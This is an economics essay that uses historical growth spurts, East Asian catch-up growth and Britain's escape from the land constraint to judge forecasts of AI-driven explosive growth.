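Incomes in Song China started falling about a century before the dynasty lost the north. From 1020 to 1120 the population grew by 0.9% a year and output by only 0.6%. Growth ended in the ordinary Malthusian way, because farmland didn't expand as fast as the population and better rice only partly offset the loss of land per person.

Total output stopped growing for a different reason. Jurchen invaders from the north-east captured Kaifeng in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest of the country by 1279. There are no national accounts for the years between 1120 and 1400. Output was 40% lower in 1400 than in 1120, even though the new Ming dynasty ruled a larger territory, and it didn't return to its 1120 level until about 1500.

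Policy held back the metal industries for longer. The Ming government minted far fewer coins and for a time made fewer weapons, and private producers didn't fully make up the difference until the Qing lifted a ban on them. The Ming official Qiu Jun estimated that the country produced only 10 to 20 percent as much metal as it had under the previous dynasty.

We cannot know whether income growth would have resumed if the invaders had stayed away, but after a century of decline there was no sign of recovery.

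### The Dutch Republic, Qing China and thinner cases

The Dutch spurt ended more gently. Dutch crews gutted, salted and barrelled herring at sea on factory ships. Shipbuilders designed a cheap, roomy cargo ship, windmills pumped water off farmland, and farmers specialised in meat and dairy while merchants imported grain. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, Broadberry and Wallis (2025) estimate that Dutch TFP grew 0.64% a year from 1540 to 1620, faster than in any period they report for eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, including the Industrial Revolution.

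It then turned sharply negative until about 1665 and was barely positive afterwards. Britain and France used tariffs and shipping laws to squeeze out Dutch traders, wars disrupted Amsterdam's finances, and Napoleon eventually annexed the country. Even so, the Dutch kept their earlier gains, though they added little to them. Incomes were about $1,140 in 1500, $1,825 in 1600 and $1,975 in 1800.

Broadberry and colleagues suggest that limited energy kept income per person below about $1,500 to $2,000 before industrialization, even in small, rich states. The Dutch level and Italy's peak of roughly $1,570 around 1400 both fit this. If China's richest region was 75% above the national average in 1020, as the Yangzi Delta was much later, its income was about $1,780 a person. Three spurts on two continents therefore seem to have levelled off in the same range. This is suggestive, but a ceiling inferred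 from how rich such places became can't also explain why they stopped growing. Britain, with its coal, passed $2,000 by 1800 and was near $3,000 by 1850.

Qing China is a weaker example than Goldstone's description implies. Its population grew much faster than its output, so income per person fell. Some of that fall may not be real, because estimated incomes around 1700 look suspiciously high. Solar notes that the preceding decades included war, a ban on sea trade and what historians have called a depression, and that the population figure for 1700 may be too low. Even so, income per person was about a quarter lower in 1840 than in 1600.

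The Roman Empire has no comparable accounts, so archaeologists rely on the number of dated shipwrecks and the amount of lead from Roman smelters in Greenland's ice. Both were high around the first century AD and later fell, but they measure trade and mining rather than income.

The evidence on the economy of the Abbasid caliphate, which ruled from Baghdad after 762, consists mainly of tax lists and scattered wages and prices from Iraq and Egypt. It suggests a prosperous period but doesn't show how fast the economy grew or exactly when growth stopped.

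### Fewer and milder setbacks

Broadberry and Wallis approach the same history through single years. They split long-run growth into two parts:

growth = (share of years with growth × average rise) + (share of other years × average fall)

The results for British income per person are surprising.

| | 1700–50 | 1750–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 52% | 54% |
| Average change in those years | +2.85% | +2.47% |
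| Average change in the other years | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| Overall growth per year | 0.15% | 0.43% |

Britain's growth rate nearly tripled as the Industrial Revolution began, entirely because bad years became milder. Growth in good years fell slightly. Across 18 European and New World countries, average growth rose from 1.40% a year in 1820–70 to 2.55% in 1950–2008. Fewer and smaller falls in income account for 79% of that increase, and stronger growth in good years accounts for 21%. Between 1348 and 1870, Italy had more runs of three or more good years than Britain or the Netherlands, but it also had more runs of bad years, and its incomes had no upward trend.

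Faster innovation may still have been important, because a steadier economy with faster technical progress would produce much the same table. For example, an economy might alternate between good and bad years, each 2.8 points away from a trend of 0.15%. If the trend rises to 0.43% and the swings shrink to 2.2 points, growth falls from 2.95% to 2.63% in good years and rises from −2.65% to −1.77% in bad years. Those figures are close to Britain's, even though the trend in this example did speed up.

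Broadberry and Wallis reply that technical progress was too small to account for the change. British TFP growth rose only from 0.05% to 0.35% a year between the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. They also reject the explanation that farming, with its bad harvests, became a smaller part of the economy. Giving farming its smaller nineteenth-century weight would have raised British growth before the Black Death only from 0.16% to 0.18%. They favour better institutions and political stability as the explanation, though these are harder to measure.

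The Dutch case supports their broader point, because TFP itself fell there for decades. Whatever the cause, a country could become rich without an especially fast boom, as long as it didn't lose the gains afterwards.

### What share of spurts lasted?

If one spurt out of N led to lasting growth, the obvious estimate of the probability that the next one will is 1/N. Laplace's rule gives a higher figure, (1 + 1) ÷ (N + 2).

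| Spurts on the list | Share that lasted | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% |

All of these are well below the 3/4 that Laplace's rule gives when the class contains only the two eras that ended in a jump. But N depends heavily on who draws up the list. Someone who insists on good evidence that population and income rose together might accept only Song China up to 1020, the Dutch Republic and Britain, which makes the share one in three. Adding medieval Italy, Qing China, Rome and the Abbasids makes it one in seven. A historian who also counted Britain's spurts of the late 1300s and late 1600s separately would get one in nine, and including societies that left few records would raise N further.

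Anyone compiling the list also has to decide what counts as a failure. The Dutch never fell back to where they had started, and Britain overtook them partly by competing in the same trades. If the two countries are counted as a single North Sea case, the list loses its best-documented failure after Song China.

The list stops at Britain, the first success, because later countries could copy what Britain had done. Stopping a count at the first success also tends to make 1/N too high. If the true chance of success were 10% for every spurt, 1/N would average about 26% over many such histories.

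### Whether each spurt was a fresh attempt

A more basic objection is that these spurts began under different conditions. Britain in 1700 had printing, gunpowder and the compass, as Song China did, but also the telescope, the barometer and ships that crossed oceans. If each spurt began from a higher technical level than the last, the chance of success probably rose over time, and an average over the whole list would underestimate the chance for a spurt that began today.

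The success came last, which seems to support the objection that the odds rose over time, but any list that stops at the first success has that order. A better test is whether later failures got further than earlier ones. If the estimate for China's richest region is right, the Dutch in 1600 were only about as rich as that region had been in 1020. Knowledge didn't always build up either, since English ironmasters had to discover coke smelting for themselves. But the Dutch did keep their gains. This is not strong evidence that the odds rose, but rising odds are at least as plausible as a constant chance.

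### Whether AI-driven growth belongs in this class

AI can be included in this reference class because a forecaster in the middle of a spurt can't easily tell it from a take-off. But the limits that ended earlier spurts may no longer apply, which is a reason to leave AI out. The last column of the table gives the closest modern counterparts.

| Limit | Past example | What could bind now |
|---|---|---|
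| Land | Song and Qing farmland per person fell as population grew | Inputs that investment can't quickly multiply, such as minerals or work only people can do |
| Energy | Muscle, wind and water powered most work | Electricity for data centres and robots |
| War | Invaders took northern China; wars weakened Dutch finance | Loss of chip factories, power stations or trade routes |
| Political closure | Ming limits on private metalworking; barriers to Dutch trade | Export controls, or laws that restrict what AI may do |

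The limit set by land has changed most. In Song China, better harvests led to more people, who then needed the extra food. Richer families today have fewer children, so population growth would not absorb the gains from a boom. Energy is less of a constraint than it was, but only because supply can grow. Power stations take years to build, and an economy doubling every two or three years would need them much faster than anyone has built them.

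War and political closure are the hardest causes to dismiss because they don't depend on the level of technology. Song China and the Dutch Republic were both technical leaders but were still vulnerable to their neighbours. In the 18 countries that Broadberry and Wallis studied, incomes fell in about a third of years in the nineteenth century and in only an eighth of years after 1950, which is a good reason to expect modern economies to keep their gains. But between 1910 and 1950, which included two world wars and the Depression, incomes rose faster in good years and fell faster in bad ones, with little overall benefit.

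The record of past spurts also reflects whether growth lasted, but explosive growth could be brief and still matter enormously. If AI raised growth to 30% a year for ten years and growth then returned to 3%, output would grow almost fourteenfold during the boom. Historians might class it with the Dutch Golden Age as a spurt that levelled off, but a forecast of explosive growth would still have been right. A low base rate for lasting growth therefore counts against forecasts of permanent acceleration much more than against forecasts of a boom. It lowers the chance of a boom only if limits like those in the table would take effect before growth reached 30%, and none of the past spurts came close to that rate.

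## Fast catch-up growth in Japan, South Korea and China

Song China's economy grew by about 1.2% a year in its best decades. Japan's grew ten times as fast in the late 1960s, and South Korea and modern China later came close to that pace for longer. These three countries grew by adopting techniques that richer countries already used, which economists call catch-up growth. Their growth is the best evidence of how quickly a large country can build factories, power stations and skills when people already know what to build.

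### How Japan reached 12% a year

Japan's catch-up began slowly. Its leaders set out to copy Western industry after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, but *How did Japan catch‐up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2026) finds that Japanese incomes began to gain on Britain's only after 1890 and on America's only after the First World War. By the paper's revised figures, Japan in 1874 was over a third richer than Maddison had estimated, so Meiji industry grew out of a fairly developed economy. Total output rose by about 3% a year from 1885 to 1940.

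According to the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2015), the Second World War wiped out nearly all of Japan's gains in income per person since the end of the nineteenth century. By 1956, income per person had again passed its 1940 level. The economist Yamamura gives these growth rates for total output.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1950–55 | 7.5% |
| 1955–60 | 9.1% |
| 1960–65 | 9.8% |
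| 1965–70 | 12.1% |
| 1970–73 | 8.6% |

Together they amount to an eightfold rise in 23 years. Some of the early growth was recovery from the war, but growth was fastest a decade after Japan had regained its old income. Rising investment better explains that later growth. Kosai, Ogino and Thompson describe steep rises in both investment and household saving in *High Economic Growth 1955–70*, and by the late 1960s Japan was investing roughly a third of its output.

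Inoue's *The Growth Experience of Japan* (1995) found that Japan's growth halved in the early 1970s mostly because the country was adding capital more slowly. *80 Years after the End of WWII*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, lists several causes: oil became expensive, the yen rose, Western countries objected to Japanese exports, and the baby boomers had finished entering the workforce. The machinery industry's catch-up with American technology had also stalled for a time.

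The last cause would have mattered even without an oil crisis. By 1973 Japanese income per person was 95% of Britain's and 69% of America's. If Japanese incomes had kept growing by 9% a year and American incomes by 2%, Japan would have caught up with America in less than six years.

### South Korea and China

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) divide each country's history since 1950 into periods of at least eight years, using a statistical procedure to find the years when growth changed most. The table shows growth in income per person, not total output.

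| Economy | Fast period | Growth per year | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–82 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| China | 1977–91 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | (data end in 2010) |

South Korean incomes rose about sevenfold in 29 years. At the American rate of 1.7% a year, the same rise would take about 115 years. Chinese incomes rose about 13-fold in 33 years, and Pritchett and Summers think no country had ever kept growth above 6% for so long.

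Growth was even faster in some single years, with total output rising by roughly 15% in South Korea in 1973 and 14% in China in 2007. Both countries invested a larger share of output than Japan had, around 40% in South Korea in 1991 and more than that in China by 2010.

South Korea's growth slowed in the 1990s, when it also had a financial crisis, and is now about 2% a year or less. China's official growth rate fell from over 10% in 2010 to about 5% by the mid-2020s. China was much further from the frontier when it slowed than Japan had been. The World Bank points out that China has had extremely high investment for decades, yet its income per person is still less than a quarter of America's. A country can therefore run short of easy gains while it still has many techniques left to copy.

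### How common growth accelerations are

Three famous successes are a poor basis for a forecast, because forecasters chose them for their outcome. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 110 countries for every case that met a fixed definition. An acceleration had to pass three tests:

- income per person grew by at least 3.5% a year for eight years;
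- this was at least 2 percentage points faster than in the preceding years;
- income ended the period above its earlier peak, which rules out simple recoveries.

"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) identifies 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, 66 of them in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. More than half the countries had at least one. In any given decade, a typical country had about a one in four chance of starting an acceleration, and growth then rose by 4.7 percentage points on average.

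Changes of political regime, economic reforms and sudden improvements in export prices barely helped Hausmann and colleagues predict when growth would accelerate. Their model gave an average probability of acceleration of only 10% for the cases where growth did accelerate, compared with 6.6% for all cases. About 85% of accelerations came without a major economic liberalisation just before or during them, and fewer than one in five liberalisations led to an acceleration.

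Growth held up better after these accelerations than after pre-industrial spurts. Of the 69 accelerations with enough later data, 37 were followed by a decade of growth above 2% a year, 16 by slower but positive growth, and 16 by falling incomes. But 2% growth only keeps pace with rich countries, so it is a weak test of whether an acceleration lasted.

Some of the 83 accelerations never happened. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the search with two newer sets of GDP figures and found only 45 of them in all three datasets. The largest acceleration on the original list was Haiti's in 1990, with growth of 12.7% a year, but in the newer data Haitian incomes fell. These GDP figures are much better than those for ancient populations, but a forecaster still shouldn't rely on any single small country.

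Even for China, the size of the take-off depends on the data. In the figures that Hausmann and colleagues used, growth nearly quadrupled around 1978, from 1.7% to 6.7% a year. In the later figures that Pritchett and Summers used, it less than doubled, from 4.3% to 7.6%.

*A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations* (Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues, 2024) objects to using one threshold for every country. The older test, which does this, finds two accelerations in Zimbabwe, where a couple of good years followed deep slumps, and none in India since the early 1990s. The paper instead sets each country's threshold at the average of its mean growth rate and the standard deviation of its growth. A country with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 5 points has to grow by more than 4%.

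One study of 181 countries from 1951 to 2023 finds 134 growth accelerations. Growth averaged 5.9% a year during them, more than six times the rate in other years, and they lasted 13.4 years on average. That average length is somewhat inflated because the study counted only accelerations that lasted at least eight years.

### Fast growers return to the average

A country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. Pritchett and Summers compared adjacent decades from the 1950s to the 2000s and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36. A very high growth rate usually reflects some temporary good fortune, so growth in the next decade is likely to be closer to average (regression to the mean).

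This gives Kahneman and Tversky's correction something it rarely has in economic history, an estimate of ρ based on many cases. Pritchett and Summers estimate that about 0.3 of a country's lead over the world average survives into the next decade. China grew by 9.7% a year per person in the 2000s and the world average was about 2%, so

forecast = 2% + 0.3 × (9.7% − 2%) ≈ 4.3%

Their fuller calculation, which accounts for poorer countries tending to grow faster, gave a growth forecast of 5.0% a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the following decade. China's official figures show growth of about 5.5% a year per person in the first decade, so the forecast was slightly low but far better than assuming that 9.7% would continue. The conventional view also did well over a shorter period. The IMF had forecast 6.5% a year for 2014–18, almost exactly what China reported. The pandemic later pulled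 the ten-year average down towards the regression's figure.

Pritchett and Summers also list all 28 periods in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years, one year more than the minimum their method allows. Of the 21 periods that had ended, 19 ended in slower growth. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth sped up again. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly average.

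The slowdown can be abrupt. Brazilian incomes grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly grew for the next 22 years. Nobody predicted this stagnation in 1980.

These results are strong evidence against extrapolating a country's boom, but much weaker evidence about AI. Each country's growth regresses towards the average of other countries, which has been stable for a long time. For example, someone who knew only Denmark's income in 1910 and its growth rate of 1.9% a year could have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1%. The world as a whole has no outside average to regress towards, and the question about AI is whether the average itself can rise.

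### The two Koreas

The strongest reason to use this reference class is the comparison between the two Koreas, which Garfinkel used to argue that a barrier can hold growth down. Korea was one country until 1945, and the North inherited most of its heavy industry and hydroelectric power. North Korea doesn't publish national accounts, but outside estimates suggest that the two halves had similar incomes until about the early 1970s and that South Koreans are now more than twenty times as rich. A gap that size opens in 50 years if one country grows about 6 percentage points a year faster than the other.

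Climate, language and earlier history can't explain why South Korea grew faster than North Korea, so government and economic institutions are the obvious candidates. But the South also had American aid and open export markets, which could explain part of the difference.

Having better institutions than North Korea wasn't enough to make South Korea grow quickly. In the figures Hausmann and colleagues used, South Korean incomes grew by only 0.6% a year before 1962 and by 6.9% a year afterwards. The take-off followed a military coup and a drive to export manufactured goods. Hausmann and colleagues found that moves towards autocracy made an acceleration more likely, but Jong-A-Pin (2006) reports that this finding came from an error in the data. Xu corrected coding errors in about a tenth of the observations and still found the link. The evidence that some barrier was holding South Korea back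 is therefore much better than the evidence about which barrier it was.

South Korean growth rose more than elevenfold within a decade, a bigger multiple than explosive growth requires. This is a useful counterexample to the claim that growth rates can't change that fast. But growth started near zero, so Benjamin Jones's objection to such ratios applies here too. The rise was only 6.3 percentage points. Excluding Haiti, the largest rise Hausmann and colleagues found was 12.7 points, in Jordan after 1973, which is less than half of what explosive growth requires.

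Barriers also seem to affect how rich a country can become more than how fast it keeps growing. Pritchett and Summers note that institutions, culture and geography change slowly, while growth rates swing widely from decade to decade, so they can't explain most of the swings. When a government removes a barrier, the country grows fast as it moves towards a higher level of income. South Korea fits this pattern, and its growth slowed as it approached that level.

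### Why catch-up has a ceiling

Roodman gives the usual reason for excluding these cases from a forecast of frontier growth, which is that such rapid growth looks like a temporary phase of catch-up and proved to be one in Japan. A Korean shipyard in the 1970s could buy foreign designs and hire foreign advisers instead of developing the technology itself. There were many techniques to copy because Britain, Germany and the United States had spent two centuries developing them, but copying alone could not take a country beyond what others had already developed.

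Catching up also relied on trade with the rest of the world. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, find that take-offs mostly go with large, steady increases in international trade, and that total investment plays a negligible role. Hausmann and colleagues agree about trade, but found that investment's share of output rose by about 16% around the start of an acceleration. A single country can sell its goods abroad and use the money to buy machines it can't yet make, but the world economy can't do this because it has nobody to trade with.

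National output in small oil producers can grow explosively for several years, but only because outsiders supply the equipment, skills and customers. Guyana's economy grew by more than 30% a year on average in the early 2020s, after foreign companies began pumping oil offshore. Pritchett and Summers leave Equatorial Guinea out of their study because its small, oil-rich economy is an extreme outlier.

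### What carries over to AI

The East Asian record helps estimate how fast people can build things, which would limit AI even if it produced new ideas very quickly. China roughly tripled its electricity generation between 2000 and 2010, or 12% a year, and its steel output rose about fivefold, or 17% a year. Skills grew more slowly, with the average schooling of South Korean adults roughly doubling between 1960 and 1990, or about 2.3% a year. AI might largely remove the limit on skills, but power stations would still have to be built.

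Investment rates give a rough idea of whether growth could go much higher. Japan in the late 1960s invested about a third of its output and grew by 12% a year, so each extra unit of yearly output took a little under three units of investment. At that ratio, 30% growth would take more than 80% of output. China needed about four units around 2010, so 30% growth would have taken more than its entire output. More saving therefore can't turn East Asian growth into explosive growth. New capital would have to yield at least twice as much output per dollar as it did in Japan.

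AI could in principle do this by replacing workers, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. Japanese steel mills needed workers, and Japan had a limited number of them. Past investment booms took place under the same kind of limit. The World Bank finds that in a typical boom, investment growth rose from about 3% to just over 10% a year, but output growth rose by only 2 percentage points.

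Catch-up growth may also become a better comparison if AI invents much faster than people can put its inventions to use. The whole world would then be in South Korea's position in 1962, with a large stock of known techniques that hardly anyone was using. If people still did most of the building, training and reorganising, the East Asian cases would suggest growth of up to about 10% a year. At that rate, world output would rise about 17-fold in thirty years. Growth of 30% a year, which no large economy has come close to, would produce the same rise in eleven years.

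## Whether AI shares the cause of Britain's take-off

Japan's boom is a poor guide to AI if it came mostly from copying, however fast it was. The Industrial Revolution's value as a guide also depends on its cause, so a forecaster can ask whether AI will change the economy in the same way as the steam engine, rather than whether it will be as important. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, argues that British growth took off when steam power removed the limit that land had always set on production, and that AI could remove the limit that labour sets today.

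### Telling better techniques from fewer people

Wages are a poor guide to productivity in a country with frequent plagues. The Black Death killed about a third of the English after 1348. The survivors had more land each, so they produced and earned more even without better techniques.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, correct for this in their estimates of English productivity from 1250 to 1870. In its simplest form, their model is

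log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

Here α measures how much wages fall as more workers share the same land. The estimate of α comes from comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the plague caused the changes in both wages and population. The 1350s are left out because a law of 1351 capped wages. The result is 0.70, so losing 10% of the workers raises wages by about 8%. Any lasting wage change that the number of workers can't explain then counts as a change in productivity.

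England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose. By 1630, both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown over that period, wages in 1630 would have been higher. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, as they would if productivity were growing.

The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income. Its estimates of productivity growth are zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is less certain than these estimates suggest. In the simple version, there is a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The margin of error on the pre-1600 estimate also includes the 0.4% a decade that Kremer's population figures imply, so the estimate doesn't rule out very slow growth.

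If growth began around 1600, the Civil War of the 1640s and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and property rights, came too late to have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest earlier candidates, including printing, the Reformation and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, asks whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive markets in this period. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that if employers always underpaid workers by the same percentage, the results wouldn't change. If underpayment gradually shrank, the model would count this as productivity growth. They expect the error to be small, but the growth they are measuring is also small, at 2% a decade. If pay rose from 80% to 90% of the value of workers' labour between 1600 and 1800, that alone would account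 for roughly a quarter of it.

### How firm the figures are

Earlier drafts of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave different rates. The table compares one from 2021 and one from 2023 with the published article.

| Version | First phase | Second phase | Rise in productivity, 1500–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 4% a decade, 1600–1810 | 18% a decade | about 440% |
| 2023 draft | 3% a decade, 1600–1760 | 6% a decade, 1770–1860 | about 130% |
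| 2025 article | 2% a decade, 1600–1800 | 5% a decade, 1810–60 | 95% |

The date, 1600, is the same in all three. The rates fell mainly because the model changed. The main model in 2021 had no capital and assumed that land stayed equally important, so its productivity estimates included the effects of new machinery and coal. The published article reports similar figures, 4% and 19%, for a model of that kind. The change matters for choosing a reference class because the 2021 draft concluded that the Industrial Revolution brought a dramatic jump in productivity growth, while the 2025 article attributes much of the same surge in output to land.

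Broadberry and Zhai, who worked from output instead of wages, find that British productivity was already growing after the Black Death, by 0.25% a year between the 1340s and the 1400s. It then fell by 0.35% a year until the 1450s and by 0.19% a year from then until the 1640s.

Much of this disagreement comes from how heavily each group weights land. Broadberry and Zhai give it 20% of the weight in production, and Bouscasse and colleagues give it 54%. With a low weight, the extra land per survivor explains little of the rise in income after the Black Death, and the rest counts as productivity. Applying Bouscasse and colleagues' weights to Broadberry and Zhai's figures reduces productivity growth after the Black Death to about 0.06% a year. But it also turns the decline between the 1450s and the 1640s into growth of about 0.16% a year, close to the rate that Bouscasse and colleagues find only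 after 1600. It is therefore uncertain that growth began around 1600. It is much safer to say that productivity was growing by the mid-seventeenth century, more than a hundred years before James Watt's first commercial engines.

### How land came to matter less

Bouscasse and colleagues also have data on land rents and capital for the years after 1760. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its capital also grew quickly. With so many more people and machines on the same land, rents should have risen sharply, but they rose only modestly. Land must therefore have become less important in production.

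In their model, output is

output = productivity × land^α × capital^β × labour^(1 − α − β)

The exponent on land falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, while capital's rises from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36. Holding the exponents fixed would raise estimated productivity growth in the last phase from 5% to 16% a decade. About two-thirds of that higher figure therefore comes from land becoming less important to production.

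The energy supply may be the reason, since coal, unlike firewood and animal feed, didn't need forests or fields. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that coal supplied 11% of the energy in England and Wales in 1560, 50% in 1700 and 92% in 1850, when it provided about 75 times as much energy as firewood had in 1700.

Land also limited how much workers could gain from better techniques. In a Malthusian economy, steady productivity growth raises wages until population growth cancels any further gain. The wage then settles above its old level by

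log of the wage gain = productivity growth ÷ (α × γ)

where γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate this for a version of the model in which the number of days people worked can vary. With land's exponent at its pre-industrial value of 0.49, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages about fourfold. With the exponent at its 1860 value of 0.22, the same productivity growth raises them 18-fold. This is a good reason to treat land as a cause of the long stagnation before industry.

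The evidence that land became less of a limit in Britain is stronger than the evidence that coal was the cause. The model doesn't include coal. Its estimate of land's importance is based on rents, which could also have stayed low because Britain imported cotton and, later, food. The world as a whole can't import such goods. The model also assumes that land's importance stayed constant until the 1760s, although coal already supplied half the energy by 1700. If land began to matter less before the 1760s, some of the productivity growth after 1600 was really part of that decline in land's importance.

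### The same growth with less land

A simpler production function shows why a fixed input matters so much. Suppose output = land^a × capital^(1 − a), where capital stands for everything people can make more of. Land stays fixed at 1, and capital starts at 1. People invest a constant share of output, enough to make capital grow by 3% a year at first, and capital never wears out.

| | Land share of one half | Land share of one tenth |
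|---|---|---|
| Output after capital doubles | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| Output after capital rises 100-fold | 10 | 63 |
| Growth of capital at that point | 0.3% a year | 1.9% a year |
| Years until capital has risen 100-fold | 600 | 195 |

With a land share of one half, a hundred times as much capital produces only ten times as much output. Each unit of capital then yields a tenth of what it did at first, so the same rate of saving makes capital grow a tenth as fast. With a land share of one tenth, growth slows much less.

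In the analogy with AI, labour takes the place of land as the input that investment can't increase. If AI did most of the work, labour's share could fall to a tenth or less, and growth would decline much more slowly.

But growth never exceeds 3% in either column. Removing a limit keeps growth from slowing but doesn't raise it above its starting rate. For growth to become explosive, new capital must also produce much more output per dollar, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation when an AI worker is cheap enough. *Explosive growth from substitution* accepts that AI could replace most labour and still be too expensive to speed up growth much, but considers this very unlikely given how fast AI is improving.

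Growth in Britain was not explosive. Even from the 1830s to the 1860s, total output grew by only a little over 2% a year, partly because producers who needed less land still needed more workers. AI systems could multiply much faster than people do, so removing the labour constraint could have a larger effect than loosening the land constraint did. That argument relies on the economics of AI, because the British record doesn't show what happens when workers can be manufactured.

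### Has labour begun to matter less?

If AI were doing to labour what coal did to land, labour's share of income should eventually fall. *Explosive growth from substitution* concedes that it hasn't fallen much so far in the 2020s. It has fallen somewhat over a longer period. Jones and Tonetti put labour's share of income in American private business at 65% in 1950, 67% in both 1975 and 2000, and 58% in 2023.

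Labour's share has fallen since 2000 at about the same proportional rate as land's exponent fell between 1760 and 1860, roughly 0.6% a year. Yet American productivity growth has slowed since 2007. Labour's share isn't quite the same measure as land's exponent, and it can fall for other reasons, such as higher profits. Even so, a shrinking share for the limiting input doesn't guarantee a boom.

Labour's share of income can also stay steady while machines replace people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that businesses had automated 33% of tasks by 1950 and 72% by 2000, but labour's share barely moved over those fifty years. Machines made the automated tasks cheap, so businesses spent a larger part of their money on the tasks that people still did.

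The essay suggests measuring two more specific things: how large the AI sector can become, and how much labour it and its suppliers need. Many people track the first, but according to the essay, no one has seriously tried to estimate the second.

Counting suppliers' wages could change the answer a great deal. If an AI company pays 10% of its revenue to its own staff and 70% to suppliers, and half of what the suppliers receive ends up as wages, labour's total share is 10% + 35%, or 45%. The company depends on people who design chips, run factories, build data centres and operate power stations, even though it looks almost fully automated. If its output doubled, it would need either many more of these people or machines that could replace them.

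### The tasks that remain

Labour is harder to replace than land was because people do so many different things. Much of what land provided was energy, and coal could replace a large part of that. No single invention before AI could replace a programmer, a nurse and an electrician. AI might in principle replace all three, but an economy with unlimited programmers would still need electricians.

This is the weak-links objection again: the scarcest tasks hold back output. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts and everything else stayed the same:

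output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If all the work people do at computers makes up a third of GDP, automating it completely would raise GDP by 50% with σ at 0.5, and by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

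These gains are so small partly because displaced workers do no other work in the calculation. If they moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by more. The result also depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating the same third of GDP would more than triple output.

The long-run outcome depends on whether any tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases, starting from the historical pattern of American business as a whole.

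| Tasks that still need people | Labour's share of income | Growth of income per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Falls to zero | Explodes |
| Ever fewer, but always some | Stays at about 64% | Rises slowly towards 19% a year |
| 3% of tasks, permanently | Rises to 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. In the middle case, growth eventually becomes very fast although labour's share hardly changes. This is a problem for the analogy with land, because AI could cause a large acceleration without the fall in labour's share that would be its main sign if the analogy held.

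Researchers disagree about which tasks might permanently need human labour. Jones and Tonetti suggest caring for a dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class, though they say only that people will probably do these for at least several decades. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) concentrates on physical work. People can keep physical jobs while computing power is limited, because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, their labour is still needed if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price.

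*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be checking what machines have done. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the essential 1% that is human oversight holds back growth. The paper also describes a more optimistic model in which people eventually do only non-essential work. Labour's share of output approaches zero, but total wages are at least as high as before AI. Something similar but milder happened to land in Britain, where rents rose while land became less important.

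Several replies to the weak-links objection concern how the models treat invention. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once. In reality, businesses would have a strong incentive to work on whatever was holding them back. The British case supports this. On Allen's account, British prices made it worth improving the steam engine, and the improved engine then relieved a shortage that had lasted for centuries.

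The same article suggests that models treat AI systems as digital workers that investment can multiply, and that they allow people and machines to do a task together. If AI made nurses and electricians more productive, their tasks would be less of a constraint even without full automation. These are proposals for better models, and they don't show how much faster growth would be. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

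Charles Jones thinks that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links. Britain's experience with land, however, is some evidence that growth can speed up well before a limit disappears. In 1860, land's exponent was still more than half its pre-industrial value, and people still needed farms for nearly all their food. But growth rose by only about one percentage point a year with this partial change, so the British case fits slow-growth forecasts for partial automation at least as well as forecasts of an explosion.

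### Why farming may belong in a different class

Matching cases by cause puts farming and industry in different reference classes, although forecasters often group them because both greatly increased output. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes the change to farming as an equally large rise in productivity that didn't make land less important. Farmers got much more food from each hectare than hunters did, but they couldn't produce more land.

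Once population growth had absorbed the gain from a better technique, output stopped growing until someone found another. If producers can replace land with something they can make more of, they can keep expanding output after the new technique has spread.

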